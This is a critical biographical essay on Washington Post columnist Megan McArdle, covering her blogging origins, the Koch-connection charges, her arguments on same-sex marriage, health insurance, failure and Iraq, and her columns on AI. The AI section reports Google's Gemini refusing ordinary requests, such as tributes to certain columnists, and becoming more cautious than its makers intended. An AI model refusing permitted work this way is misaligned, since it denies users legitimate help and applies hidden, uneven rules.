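# Megan McArdle: career, economic commentary and views on AI

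## From the Jane Galt blog to the Washington Post

Megan McArdle is an American opinion columnist at the Washington Post. She writes about economics, business and public policy as a libertarian, favouring wide individual freedom, free markets and a small role for government. She started in 2001 as an unpaid blogger under a pen name and was among the first bloggers to join the staff of established publications. Admirers and critics both draw on the opinions she has published over the past quarter of a century.

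### Student politics and business school

*What's Your Story?* (Miller, 2007) is an interview with McArdle about her early years. It gives her own account, as told to a friendly publication, the magazine of America's Future Foundation, a group that promotes young conservatives and libertarians.

McArdle grew up in Manhattan among Democrats and studied English at the University of Pennsylvania, where she protested against the 1991 Gulf War and joined a demonstration by ACT UP, the AIDS campaign group. By 2007 she thought little of this activism, saying she had joined the groups because her friends belonged to them. In her junior year she took a job as a canvasser for the Public Interest Research Groups, a nonprofit founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that raised money for causes such as the Sierra Club. She called it "the most deceptive, evil place I've ever worked", complaining that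 it did what it accused other employers of doing and used canvassing to collect names for telemarketers.

McArdle connects this job with her move from the left to libertarianism. Miller writes that the job "hurried along" a change that had already begun, a more cautious account than the conversion story others have made of it. Nobody from the organisation gives its side in the profile.

She graduated in 1994 without a plan and later applied to the University of Chicago's business school. She told Miller that at Pennsylvania she had been like a trained seal in economics, producing a consumption function (the formula that links household spending to income) for the exam and then forgetting it. The subject stuck only when she took John Huizinga's macroeconomics course at Chicago, where she earned her MBA in 2001. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Megan McArdle, MBA'01*, she said she had kept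 the school's habit of asking what would make any proposition untrue, especially when she wants it to be true. Her most vivid memory was of the economist Austan Goolsbee questioning 60 MBA students until they saw that the merger of AOL and Time Warner was bound to fail. They had spent the recruiting season praising the deal to the banks and consultancies that had worked on it.

An MBA is a management degree, and McArdle has no research training in economics. That matters a little, because economics became her subject.

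### "Live from the WTC"

The management consultancy DiamondCluster offered McArdle a job for after graduation but withdrew the offer after the stock market bubble burst, and she moved back in with her parents. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which she lost several friends, she went to work for a cleanup crew at the World Trade Center site as what she called "an executive copy girl". She had a trailer, a dial-up connection and idle time, some of which she spent reading blogs, especially law professor Glenn Reynolds's Instapundit. That November she started her own blog, "Live from the WTC".

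Readers came through links from other blogs. Over the Christmas break she emailed Reynolds about the philosopher Cornel West and race relations at her old university. He posted the message with a link to her blog, and his readers followed it. In January 2002, while waiting for someone to repair the office copier, she wrote a long post on why the government should abolish the corporate income tax. Several sites linked to it, including the libertarian blog Samizdata. She remembered thinking, "Wow, so this is what my audience wants," and she began to write more about economics and less about her dog, before any editor had paid her to cover the subject.

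She signed the blog "Jane Galt", a play on John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which the most productive members of society go on strike against a state that lives off them. McArdle told Miller that she chose the name to annoy a commenter on a New York Times forum who called everyone to the right of Chairman Mao a "Randroid". Yasha Levine and Mark Ames, two journalists hostile to her, wrote in Naked Capitalism's *Project S.H.A.M.E* (2012) that she used it because she feared persecution for her views. Their evidence is her remark that she could not discuss politics with anyone on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. In Miller's profile, that remark explains why she wanted a blog, not why she hid her name.

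In November 2002 she moved the site and renamed it Asymmetrical Information. The name adapts "information asymmetry", the economist's term for a deal in which one side knows more than the other, as when a used car's seller knows its faults and the buyer does not. By then it was a group blog, though she wrote most of it. The occasional contributors were Zimran Ahmed, who wrote as "Winterspeak", and a blogger called "Mindles H. Dreck", whose own site had linked to the corporate tax post. She published "Jane's Law", a much-repeated maxim about how partisans behave in and out of power, on the blog in May 2003.

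### From blogger to salaried columnist

In March 2002 Andrew Leonard, an editor at the online magazine Salon, commissioned McArdle's first freelance article, on the antitrust case over Netscape and Microsoft. She still had no settled profession, and she applied unsuccessfully to the US Foreign Service. In the summer of 2003 The Economist interviewed her for a writing job. She had too few published articles to submit, so she sent blog posts. When Anthony Gottlieb, who edited the magazine's website, called to offer her the job, she accepted before he could tell her the salary.

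At The Economist she covered American economic policy, and in October 2006 she founded its economics blog, Free Exchange. The magazine prints most of its articles unsigned, so during her four years there, her own site remained the place where readers could tell which opinions were hers. In August 2007 The Atlantic hired her as a full-time blogger in Washington. She kept the name Asymmetrical Information and wrote in the same style, as in a 2009 post titled "A Long, Long Post About My Reasons For Opposing National Health Care".

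By 2010 McArdle was The Atlantic's business and economics editor, and in February of that year the magazine replaced her blog's title, like nearly all the others, with the author's name. She left in June 2012 to become a special correspondent for Newsweek and The Daily Beast, then a joint operation. Her beat there was business, economics and public policy, according to The Daily Beast's *Megan McArdle*. A year later she announced a move to Bloomberg View, the opinion arm of the financial news company, where she stayed until 2018. *The Up Side of Down*, her book about failure, came out while she was there.

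McArdle continued to publish often after she became a salaried journalist. The Outline's *Megan McArdle has a lot of bad ideas*, a hostile profile from the Bloomberg years, complained that she published five times a week. Salaried work did end her use of the pseudonym Jane Galt, and it meant readers could expect more disclosure. She had blogged as a private person with opinions about taxes, but as a business editor at The Atlantic she wrote about laws in which companies and their owners had money at stake, so readers had reason to ask about her connections to them. In February 2012 she told readers that her husband had once held a fellowship from the Charles G. Koch Foundation and worked for Reason, a libertarian magazine that had received Koch charitable money. Her connections to the Koch family later became the main factual charge against her.

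### The Post's choice and the reaction

The Post announced on 13 February 2018 that McArdle would join its opinion section on 1 March. In a statement reproduced in Roush's *Washington Post hires McArdle from Bloomberg View*, Fred Hiatt, who ran the editorial page, credited her with "one of the liveliest, smartest, least predictable takes" on policy and politics. He praised her range, citing the history of washing machines as one example, and said the paper wanted to deepen its economic and financial coverage. The notice also listed fellowships at the New America Foundation and the University of Chicago's Institute of Politics, and a visiting professorship at Duke University's public policy school.

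Within days the culture magazine Paste ran an opinion piece replying to Hiatt, *Megan McArdle Is the Poster Child for Failing Upward in America*, which rejects each adjective in his statement. It argues that wealth and connections carried her from job to job despite her poor judgement. The evidence is mostly her own old writing: a post from before the invasion of Iraq that ridiculed forecasts of a war costing trillions of dollars, a calm assessment of subprime mortgages in 2007, and a 2017 column on the Grenfell Tower fire in London. The first two aged badly. But the writer picked the worst of some sixteen years of near-daily output, so the piece can't show how often she was wrong. It is also careless with her biography, placing the canvassing job after her Chicago degree when it came years before.

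Like Paste, Mediaite criticized the appointment, and the headline of its *WaPo Hiring Megan McArdle is Their Worst Move* ranked it with the Post's support for the Iraq war. Outside the Beltway's *Megan McArdle Hired as WaPo Columnist* expressed amazement, despite some disagreements with her, at the "sheer vitriol" directed at someone so polite and so ready to grant the merits of opposing views. The Free Press' *The Queen of Unpopular Opinions* later noted the same split among her readers, with a loyal following and an angry comments section. In 2012, the New York Times columnist David Brooks had placed her among bloggers who start from libertarian premises without applying them in a "doctrinaire way", which is close to what Hiatt said he was hiring her for.

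### The Koch charges

The industrialists Charles and David Koch financed libertarian and conservative organisations for decades. Paste's writer called McArdle a lifelong friend of their empire and took most of the supporting detail from Naked Capitalism, a finance blog that had published Levine and Ames's list of her connections in September 2012. In 2009 Playboy had run an article by Levine and Ames that presented the first protest of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, as a Koch-backed operation made to look like a popular protest. McArdle attacked it in The Atlantic, and Playboy took it down after the criticism. Levine and Ames's quarrel with McArdle is a reason to check their list, but a good part of it holds up.

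According to Levine and Ames, McArdle received journalism training from the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian educational body. They also report that she taught on its summer journalism programme in 2011 and hosted its fiftieth-anniversary dinner that October, where Charles Koch was the main speaker. Zywicki (2010), who sat on the institute's board, confirmed in *On Charles and David Koch* that Charles Koch chaired it. On the day of the dinner, *Atlas Shrugged* (2011), a hostile blog named after Rand's novel, sarcastically wished McArdle luck as host. Even her defender Joyner (2012), in *Megan McArdle*, accepted that she had attended a training course and done some work with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Charles Koch helped to found.

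Joyner objected to the headline, which called McArdle a covert Republican Party activist. She had publicly endorsed Barack Obama in 2008, and commentators counted her among the "ObamaCons", conservatives and libertarians who backed the Democrat. Levine and Ames also overstate one of their stronger pieces of evidence. They write that America's Future Foundation singled her out in January 2009 for a "leadership role" in rebranding the Republican Party, but when they later quote more of the foundation's sentence, it describes the event's speakers as a group. By their account, McArdle did use the event to discuss how Republicans could win the 2010 midterm elections, which is a kind of partisan strategy but hardly covert.

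The accusation of concealment is harder to dismiss. McArdle mentioned in her 2009 attack on the Playboy article that she had seen Koch at private events, and she later made the February 2012 disclosure. But that disclosure, as Levine and Ames quote it, concerns her husband's ties. It leaves out her own work for an institute that Charles Koch chaired, although she had hosted a gala for it four months earlier. Their description of the disclosure as "partial" seems fair. The disclosure is also the closest thing to an answer from McArdle, although she wrote it seven months before their list appeared.

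In 2009, McArdle wrote that she saw no evidence of Koch money in FreedomWorks, an activist group linked to the early Tea Party. Paste quotes the line to discredit her, but she was probably right about the funding. A Slate journalist reported that FreedomWorks existed because it had wanted to break away from the Kochs, and that critics "constantly and wrongly" accused it of taking their money. Media Matters (2010), a liberal watchdog, noted that David Koch co-founded Citizens for a Sound Economy, which later became FreedomWorks, but that history doesn't contradict the Slate report.

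Nobody has documented that the Kochs paid for or directed her columns. Levine and Ames infer it from her agreement with them. For instance, she mocked alarm about formaldehyde while Koch Industries, which makes the chemical, was lobbying against its classification as a carcinogen. A libertarian will often agree with libertarian donors without being told to, so the coincidence fits either explanation. Paste's writer also repeats a blogger's claim about why McArdle left The Atlantic, with no evidence except the blogger's word. Levine and Ames, writing three months after her departure and eager for material, made no such claim.

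### Present positions

In February 2025 the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, announced that its opinion pages would argue daily for personal liberties and free markets, and many writers and editorial board members left, as Mediaite's *WaPo's New Opinion Editor On The Paper's Pivot* recounts. McArdle stayed, and the section's stated position is now much closer to her own. She was making free-market arguments long before Bezos bought the paper in 2013. The conservative site NewsBusters therefore got the order of events wrong in *BEZOS ENERGY* (2026), which presented her column of 21 June 2026, on socialism's return to fashion, as a sign that his reforms had taken hold among the old guard.

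McArdle can safely be described as a Post columnist, but it is uncertain whether she also sits on the editorial board. The distinction matters because the board's unsigned editorials speak for the newspaper, while a columnist's signed pieces give her own opinions. In *Megan McArdle*, Khan introduced her to podcast listeners in 2026 as a columnist and "op-ed board member", which the Post has not confirmed. Sullivan, a former Atlantic colleague, went through her current jobs the same year in *Megan McArdle On DC Elites In A Failing Republic* and did not mention a board seat.

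Since 2025 she has also been a contributing writer at The Dispatch, a centre-right online magazine, a role that Sullivan and Khan both mention. She has two podcasts, one at the Post and one outside it. The outside one, Central Air, is a weekly conversation about politics from the centre, with the journalists Josh Barro and Ben Dreyfuss. The first regular edition appeared on 15 October 2025, and Barro writes in *Introducing Central Air* that the show grew out of trial episodes the three had made the previous winter. It was still running in late 2026. Reletter's newsletter listing, *Central Air*, counts 68 issues, including a recent one on how Republicans were taking their election loss.

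McArdle hosts the Post's Reasonably Optimistic. In autumn 2026, episodes came out on Wednesdays and Fridays, usually with one guest, and the episode notes from The Washington Post (2026) run to 13 November. That autumn she interviewed a political scientist about what voters want from immigration policy and the economist Owen Zidar about the owners of car dealerships and beverage distributors who have quietly become rich. On 23 October she had no guest and spent 27 minutes discussing Netflix's business troubles.

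## Arguments about markets, government and failure

Most of the ideas in McArdle's columns date from her years as a blogger, and the one that has spread most widely is a joke about partisanship.

### Jane's Law

McArdle wrote in "Jane's Law", posted on 21 May 2003, that devotees of the party in power "are smug and arrogant" and devotees of the party out of power "are insane". Its premise is that partisans' behaviour depends on whether their party is in power, whatever they believe, so the two sides should switch behaviour when power changes hands.

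Barry Popik's *The party in power is smug* traces the phrase through other writers. In 2003 its obvious targets were Democrats. When the Republicans lost Congress in November 2006, the journalist David Weigel wrote that they had gone insane almost at once, if they weren't already. McArdle applied the law herself two days after Barack Obama's election in 2008, mocking a conservative website for wanting a secret police. In the same post she praised the many commentators who were taking the result calmly, but the law doesn't specify how many sane people on the losing side would refute it.

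Some evidence supports the underlying idea. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent studied more than a century of letters to the New York Times for *American Conspiracy Theories* (2014) and found that accusations of conspiracy tended to fall on whichever party held the White House. The symmetry is harder to defend, because a rule that assigns faults by who holds power can't account for a period in which one party behaves worse than the other. The rule works better as a description of a temptation to resist than as a law. The law professor Eugene Volokh treated it that way in 2008, when he hoped that people on his own side would prove their half of it wrong.

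### Same-sex marriage and the marginal case

On 2 April 2005, when Massachusetts was the only state that let same-sex couples marry, McArdle published a very long post on the subject, announcing in the title that it would support neither side. She wrote that she had no opinion on the question and did not plan to form one. She criticized an argument she kept hearing from supporters, that letting gay couples marry could not affect marriage because the supporters themselves would marry either way. A reader later pasted the text of the post under a reprint of Steinfels (2007), *A Liberal Explains His Rejection of Same-Sex Marriage*.

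Her answer uses the economic idea of the marginal case. A tax rise leaves most people's working hours alone but changes the behaviour of those already close to working less, such as a consultant who turns down a project because he would keep only 60 cents of each dollar. Similarly, the marginal candidate for marriage may be "some high school dropout in Tuscaloosa" rather than the educated friend who finds the worry ridiculous.

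She backed this with three examples of reforms whose supporters had laughed at the warnings. By her account, senators refused to cap the income tax at 10 per cent because they thought voters would never accept so high a rate. Reformers who opened welfare to unmarried mothers could not imagine anyone having a baby for a small benefit, yet the share of black children born outside marriage rose from roughly 25 per cent in the early 1960s to over 70 per cent by 1990. Supporters of easier divorce expected it to help a few desperate couples. Each time, she argued, the first people to change their behaviour made it easier for others to follow, so the law weakened the custom that everyone had relied on to limit its effects. She then quoted G. K. Chesterton's parable of a fence across a road, in which a reformer who can't see the fence's use must find it before he is allowed to clear the fence away.

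McArdle said she was not offering a general rule against reform, and she admitted that the post probably helped the opponents of same-sex marriage. "This humility is what I want from liberals when approaching market changes," she wrote, and she was now asking it of libertarians too. She proved the modest but sound point that a person's inability to imagine behaving differently is poor evidence of how everyone else would behave.

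Alas' *Interesting Discussion on Same-Sex Marriage* collected the replies to McArdle. Several objected that welfare paid unmarried mothers and divorce reform let unhappy spouses leave, but letting gay couples marry changes no heterosexual's incentives. The blogger Jim Henley asked for one case where opening an institution to one group had weakened it among another. McArdle had none, only the social conservatives' suggestion that people marry partly to take on "an explicitly gendered role". Another blogger, Kip Esquire, wrote "The margin be damned", objecting that her examples discriminated against nobody, whereas the marriage laws excluded him.

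She also picked three reforms that, by her account, went wrong, and none that critics had wrongly feared. The welfare example is weaker than she suggested, because the real value of benefits fell from the mid-1970s while births outside marriage kept rising. The Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country in 2015. On the question she left open, *Twenty Years of Legal Marriage for Same-Sex Couples in the United States* (2024), a RAND Corporation review of the research, found no sign that it had harmed marriage among other couples.

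### The case against national health insurance

McArdle stayed neutral on marriage reform because of her doubts about the effects of big reforms. The same doubts led her to firmly oppose national health insurance in 2009, as Congress debated what became the Affordable Care Act.

In a post of 28 July 2009, McArdle considered what would happen if the government became the dominant buyer of health care. Such a buyer, she argued, decides what standard of treatment is acceptable, refuses to pay for anything above it, and eventually controls prices. In an extract republished by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, she predicted that populist politicians and a budget problem would eventually coincide, "and the pharma profits would go". Companies would then close their laboratories and make cheap copies of drugs they already had. She added that she favoured competition, not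 business.

Her second objection was about liberty, arguing that a government that pays for everyone's care acquires an interest in how everyone lives. In the passage quoted in First Things' *McArdle on Health Care*, she pointed to the growing number of news stories treating fat people as a burden on the budget.

Ezra Klein, then a blogger at the Washington Post, replied that in 1,600 words McArdle had not linked to one study or given a single number "that she didn't make up". He concluded that her case was based on a visceral hatred of government. That conclusion is a guess about her motive, but his criticism of her evidence was fair. It matters because her argument depends on how much research a given price cut would prevent and how many people that research would have saved.

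McArdle came closest to answering in August, while arguing with other critics, who kept telling her that other rich countries spend less and live longer. In a post excerpted in Isegoria's *Innovation is horribly wasteful and inefficient* (2009), she replied that those countries spend less through the price controls she feared, and that this works only because Americans still pay enough to make new drugs worth inventing. She compared them to children who can safely skip vaccination because everyone around them is vaccinated. The journalist Matt Steinglass had cited the Netherlands, where the insurers are private. McArdle called those insurers tightly regulated utilities and said Dutch drug prices were set from an average of what nearby governments pay. She granted that the American system was wasteful, but said innovation is too, since a drug researcher can work a whole career without seeing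 one product through its final trials. She argued that a government trying to be efficient would struggle to fund such research.

This explains how the effect would work but still not how large it would be. In a passage reproduced in Coyote Blog's *Ezra Klein, There Is A Reason You Can't Get An Answer* (2009), Klein asked whether the country should double or triple its spending if spending drives innovation. He had also noticed that people who raised the innovation argument often wanted to means-test Medicare, the public insurance for the over-65s, or make patients pay more, and those measures would also cut profits. McArdle did put the American share of European drug companies' profits at 80 to 90 per cent, according to the economics blog Angry Bear, which answered that the government already funds much of the underlying research.

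In *McArdle vs. National Health Care*, the philosopher John Holbo (2009) complained that McArdle counted only what might go wrong and refused to look at the bills before Congress. McArdle told him she would "probably cave" if liberals first used prizes, non-profits or a public research agency to build an alternative to the profit model that produced as much per dollar and could grow. In *There Are Some Things That (Government) Money Can’t Buy*, Holbo (2009) thought this absurd, since it required reformers to achieve the result before planning for it. He argued that governments run economies badly because they lack the information that market prices carry, but that medical research needs money, which a government can supply, rather than price information.

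Her condition is more reasonable than Holbo allowed. A government can try out research prizes on a small scale without changing insurance. Holbo also asserted that public money would buy the same results "dollar for dollar", but he gave no more figures than she had. The American Prospect passed on a neater reply from another blogger, who argued that weapons have kept improving even though the Pentagon is their dominant buyer. The magazine recognized the flaw in this comparison, which is that nobody holds down the Pentagon's costs the way reformers hoped to hold down medical costs.

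McArdle later made predictions about the health care reform that her critics could check. Isegoria's *8 Predictions for Health Care* reproduces them. She predicted that Congress would repeal at least one of the reform's main sources of funding, and she gave an 80 per cent chance of substantial price controls on drugs and medical technology by 2030. The first prediction came true in 2019, when Congress repealed the excise tax on expensive employer plans before anyone had paid it. Whether the second has come true is arguable. A 2022 law lets Medicare negotiate the prices of selected drugs, and the first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to reduce the number of new drugs over thirty years by about 13, out of some 1,300. McArdle had warned that far broader controls would slow innovation "to a crawl".

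### "Myth Diagnosis"

In the spring of 2010, McArdle cited studies in *Myth Diagnosis*, an article for The Atlantic that questioned whether going without health insurance kills people. The Urban Institute, a Washington research body, had estimated that it killed about 20,000 Americans a year. Klein had relied on that estimate when he accused Senator Joseph Lieberman of being willing to let hundreds of thousands die.

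The estimate came from two studies that used data from the 1970s and 1980s. Both counted people as uninsured if they had no insurance at the first interview, although many would soon have found some. The uninsured were also poorer and more likely to smoke, and the larger study had no data on smoking. McArdle preferred an analysis of more than 600,000 people by Richard Kronick, a former adviser to the Clinton administration, who found no significantly higher risk of death among the uninsured. She added that death rates do not visibly drop when Americans reach 65 and qualify for Medicare, and that a randomised experiment by Rand, with almost 4,000 subjects, found that more generous insurance led people to use more care with almost no gain in health. She concluded that lacking health insurance "quite possibly" harms your health no more than lacking flood insurance.

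The Rand experiment supports McArdle's argument less than it appears to, because it compared better insurance with worse and left nobody uninsured. Five health researchers made a broader complaint in a letter that The Atlantic did not print, which appeared on The Incidental Economist as *Our Unpublished Response to McArdle*. They accused her of cherry-picking and of ignoring every contrary study published since 1994, including several that found a 35 to 43 per cent greater risk of death among uninsured people over eight to ten years. The complaint about selection holds, but the newer studies were also observational, so her doubt about the older ones applies to them too. The researchers also overstated the evidence available in 2010 when they called the link nearly "an incontrovertible truth".

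McArdle had thought that a trial randomly assigning people to have insurance or go without would be too expensive and unlikely to attract volunteers, but Oregon had already held a lottery in 2008 for places on Medicaid, the public programme for the poor. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker and colleagues, 2013) found that after two years the winners had less depression and less financial strain, but no significant change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. These results seemed to support her view. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) then studied letters that the tax authorities had sent to a random selection of households that had paid a penalty for lacking cover. The letters led more people to buy insurance, and among the previously uninsured aged 45 to 64 there was one fewer death for every 1,648 people sent a letter. Insurance does therefore save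 lives, and McArdle was right that the research available in 2010 could not establish how many. But she was wrong to infer that an effect the data did not show clearly "must be small", since even a large effect can be missed when the data are poor.

McArdle's article acknowledged that infants and people with HIV probably benefit from insurance, and that insurance protects people from enormous bills. *Give Me Insurance Or Give Me Death*, in The New Republic, called that financial protection the main point of reform and predicted that McArdle would agree. *Medical Spending*, in the same magazine, pointed out a tension between her doubt that medical care does much for the people who lack it and her strong opposition to price controls that might reduce the supply. She could answer that future drugs may be worth more than extra appointments now, but that would credit unknown treatments with benefits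 she doubted in known ones.

### How doctrinaire a libertarian?

David Brooks described McArdle as a libertarian who is not "doctrinaire". Her opposition in late 2008 to the proposed federal rescue of the American car industry is a weak test of that description, because any libertarian would have opposed it, and so did many conservatives. Brooks was also a friendly judge, having quoted her posts approvingly at the time. The rescue went ahead, and General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy in 2009 with public funding. The Treasury eventually recovered all but about $9 billion of the $80 billion it had put into the industry, a smaller loss than opponents had feared.

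Ron Paul, the Texas congressman who ran for president in 2008, was the country's most popular libertarian politician. McArdle criticised him for not strongly disavowing racist statements in his newsletters, for his tax credit proposals and for being vague about which spending he would cut. In 2010 she said he "doesn't understand anything about monetary policy". She was willing to attack a hero of her own side, but this is weak evidence that she was flexible about doctrine, because a strict libertarian could think Paul a poor advocate for the cause.

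Tax is a better test. Miller called her a libertarian who "doesn't care about the income tax", and in the marriage post she wrote that rates above 10 per cent did not horrify her. She also told Holbo that 80 to 90 per cent of her libertarianism was practical, based on her judgement that government programmes usually do more harm than good. But when he asked whether she would support universal health care and generous pensions if they did everything their creators promised, she said no, because she did not think they added much value. Brooks was right about how she argues, but it is hard to see what result would have changed her mind on the welfare state.

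### Failing well

*The Up Side of Down*, published in 2014, grew out of the same suspicion of planners. Most new products and small businesses fail. Since nobody can pick the winners beforehand, McArdle argues, people and institutions succeed by failing well, which means recognising a mistake early, limiting the damage and recovering. For a business, that means trying things cheaply and dropping the bad ones before they ruin the company. She thinks America's great advantage is its willingness to let people and firms fail and start again.

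McArdle uses bankruptcy law as an example of recovery from failure. Americans who cannot pay their debts can usually give up some assets, have most unsecured debts cancelled within months and try something else, while many European countries have kept debtors paying for years. Research comparing US states partly supports her view. Fan and White (2003), in *Personal Bankruptcy and the Level of Entrepreneurial Activity*, found that homeowners were 35 per cent more likely to own a business in states that protected the whole value of their home from creditors than in states that protected little of it. But Berkowitz and White (2004), in *Bankruptcy and Small Firms' Access to Credit*, found that lenders refused small firms more often and charged them higher interest in states with more lenient rules.

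Her example from criminal justice is Hawaii's HOPE programme, which Judge Steven Alm began in 2004. Under ordinary probation, officers let missed appointments and failed drug tests pile up until a judge lost patience and sent the offender to prison for years. Alm jailed people at once for each violation, but only for a few days. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, reported a randomised trial with 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, against 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of drug tests and the others 46 per cent. Judges revoked probation for 7 per cent of the HOPE group and 15 per cent of the others. The results fit her thesis, since small, certain penalties seemed to stop small failures from growing into large ones.

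HOPE did not do as well elsewhere. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore et al., 2016) reported on copies of the programme in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with more than 1,500 probationers. Overall, HOPE made no significant difference to new arrests. Alm's own energy may have mattered more than the design, or Honolulu's ordinary probation may have been unusually lax. Either way, the book's most striking numbers are weaker support for a general rule than they were when it came out in 2014.

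People with more resources can also recover from failure more easily. When McArdle's consulting job vanished, she could go back to her parents' home. During the dispute over "Myth Diagnosis", she wrote, "I have immense resources at my disposal, most of them non-monetary," which The American Prospect held against her. The book partly answers this objection, since easy bankruptcy helps people without rich parents recover. But the government provides that protection at creditors' expense, and a reader who accepts the argument for it may wonder why the same argument shouldn't extend to health insurance.

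### Iraq

McArdle's largest public mistake was supporting the Iraq war, which she did before and after the invasion of March 2003. Her error was common knowledge among bloggers by January 2007, when Daniel (2007) mocked her handling of it in *Back up on that horse!*. In his parody, the people who had been right must not act smug, everyone should learn from the experience, and the war's opponents were the ones who had made up their minds before hearing any arguments.

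McArdle followed with "I Wuz Wrong" in The Atlantic on 27 August 2010, when economics bloggers were publishing lists of their own errors. Jake Seliger's *Being wrong and a partial list of ways I've been wrong* mentions another of hers, her belief in the "Great Moderation", the supposed end of violent swings in the economy. Her admission that she had been wrong to back the Iraq war was only partial.

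McArdle recognized her mistake seven years after the invasion, which was slow by the standard of her own book. A commentator can do little to limit the damage of a war once it has begun, but she could still have asked why the war's opponents had made better forecasts than she had. If Daniel's parody is fair, her first instinct was to find fault with how they had reached those forecasts.

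## AI, jobs and bias in her columns and talks

In February 2024, McArdle took up AI because of a dispute over the image generator Google had added to its chatbot, Gemini. People who asked it for popes, Vikings or America's Founding Fathers got female popes, Black Vikings and Founders of several races. *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?*, in The Week, reported that a simple request for a pope produced a Southeast Asian woman and a Black man in vestments. Google soon backed down, conceding that Gemini was "missing the mark".

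McArdle was relaxed about Gemini's pictures at first. She said that popes have to be male under the present rules, but that the Catholic Church might well have an African pope before long, and she didn't understand why people should "freak out" when Gemini drew one.

Gemini's text answers bothered her more than its images. In "Female popes? Google's amusing AI bias underscores a serious problem", published at the end of that month, she reported that Gemini readily condemned the Holocaust but hedged about Stalin and Mao, and that it would praise essays for abortion rights but not essays against them. When it stopped answering requests to praise politicians, she asked for tributes to journalists. It wrote a sonnet about her but refused to write a tribute to her Post colleague George Will, who is a little to her right. It would praise the New York Times columnist David Brooks but not his colleague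 Ross Douthat. Slanted text is harder to spot than an obvious mistake like a female pope, because a reader who doesn't know the subject may take it for neutral.

She inferred that Gemini had exposed an unwritten rule in technology companies, universities and newsrooms that attacking the right is safe but attacking the left rarely is. People who all follow such a rule would not notice it in their product.

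Others blamed overcorrection. Image models learn from existing pictures, and earlier ones had drawn only white people as chief executives and only minorities as prisoners. David Gilbert of Wired, quoted in The Week, thought Gemini's output was probably "overcompensation" for that pattern. Google similarly said that its engineers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without making exceptions for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become more cautious than they intended. Overcorrection explains the pictures better than politics does, since Gemini also drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, which no progressive can have wanted. It is a weaker explanation for why the refusals fell mostly on one side, but McArdle tried only a few prompts, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

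Later research used a proper sample. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. McArdle was right about the direction of the slant, though by then people saw less of it in Google's models than in any other company's. The study measured perceived slant, and an answer can look slanted to most people and still be correct.

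### The professional class

Two months after the Gemini column, McArdle (2024) asked in *What happens when the professional class loses out to AI?* whether educated, well-paid people who work with words, numbers and ideas would accept the advice they had given factory workers. The Post published the column on 29 April 2024, and it also circulated under the headline *AI is coming for the professional class. Expect outrage -- and fear*.

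McArdle voted for Bill Clinton believing that the country should accept trade and automation because they made it richer, send more children to college and retrain older workers for service jobs. She wrote that she still thought this advice broadly correct. In 1973, when she was born, graduates earned about 40 per cent more than other workers, and by 2024 they earned close to 80 per cent more. She suspected that AI would now take many of the jobs that paid graduates this premium.

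To show that machines need not favour the educated, McArdle quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2002 that the idea that they do is "a 20th-century phenomenon". In the 19th century, steam-driven machines had replaced skilled artisans. Acemoglu's explanation was that inventors design machines for whichever workers are plentiful. Unskilled labour was abundant in the English cities of the early 19th century, so it was profitable to build machines that unskilled people could run. In the 20th century, the growing supply of graduates made it profitable to build tools for them. By that reasoning, a country full of graduates should get more tools that help them. AI may be an exception, but the quotation doesn't show that it is. McArdle needed evidence about AI itself, and hers was mainly what chatbots could already do with words and how fast they were improving.

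The more original part of the column is about politics. McArdle cited a Congressional Budget Office report that average incomes rose in every income quintile of American households between 1979 and 2020, with the largest gains at the top. People like her had kept telling displaced factory workers about such gains, and the workers had kept replying that they cared about their place in society as well as what they could buy. In the column, which Oregon's Bend Bulletin (2024) reprinted, she agreed with them. That is a considerable concession from a libertarian, because defenders of free trade usually measure its benefits by what people can consume.

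She then applied it to her own class. If AI took over high-status work and left people to chop vegetables and help the elderly to the bathroom, she thought the working class might gain in relative position. The educated would then revolt, as workers had when they turned to protectionism and Donald Trump. She expected the political battles to be even more destructive this time because knowledge workers are closer to power. Sweaty Spice's *Like a Broken Clock... The WaPo's Megan McArdle* quotes her closing passage, which calls this "a Ragnarok of the reasoning class".

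The blogger at Sweaty Spice, a product manager who normally thinks little of her, agreed with her about the jobs but not about the battle, expecting the owners of capital to crush any revolt. Others thought the professionals would win. The Glittering Eye's *Automating the Professions* argues that lawyers and doctors have the political clout to keep machines out of their work, much as licensing already keeps out competitors. Coyote Blog's *What If The Hand Loom Weavers Were Children of the Nobility?* (2025) makes the same case by contrasting the powerless weavers who lost out in the 19th century with doctors, who have repeatedly fought off attempts by Congress to cut their Medicare payments.

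Some evidence supports the second group. Hollywood's writers won contractual limits on the studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, though a union contract falls far short of Ragnarok. By the spring of 2026, the angriest opposition was to data centres, and it included violence. People object to data centres for reasons that have little to do with graduates' careers, so this backlash doesn't confirm her forecast. The large loss of professional jobs on which the forecast depends hasn't happened yet.

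### The Luddite argument

A year later McArdle described the same disruption more hopefully. On 9 April 2025 she spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver and recorded an interview there with Kay, *Lessons from the Luddites on Adapting to AI*. She drew a comparison with the Luddites, the English textile workers of the early 19th century who broke machines that threatened their trade.

She assumed that AI will displace a great many workers, possibly including her. She accepted that the Luddites were right that machines would ruin their livelihoods, and that a cloth finisher in 1812 would have taken no comfort in knowing the country would be rich a century later. But she argued that later generations gained enormously from industry, in ways the Luddites could not have foreseen and would have prevented had they won. She concluded that people who halt progress to protect themselves are taking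 something from those who come after them.

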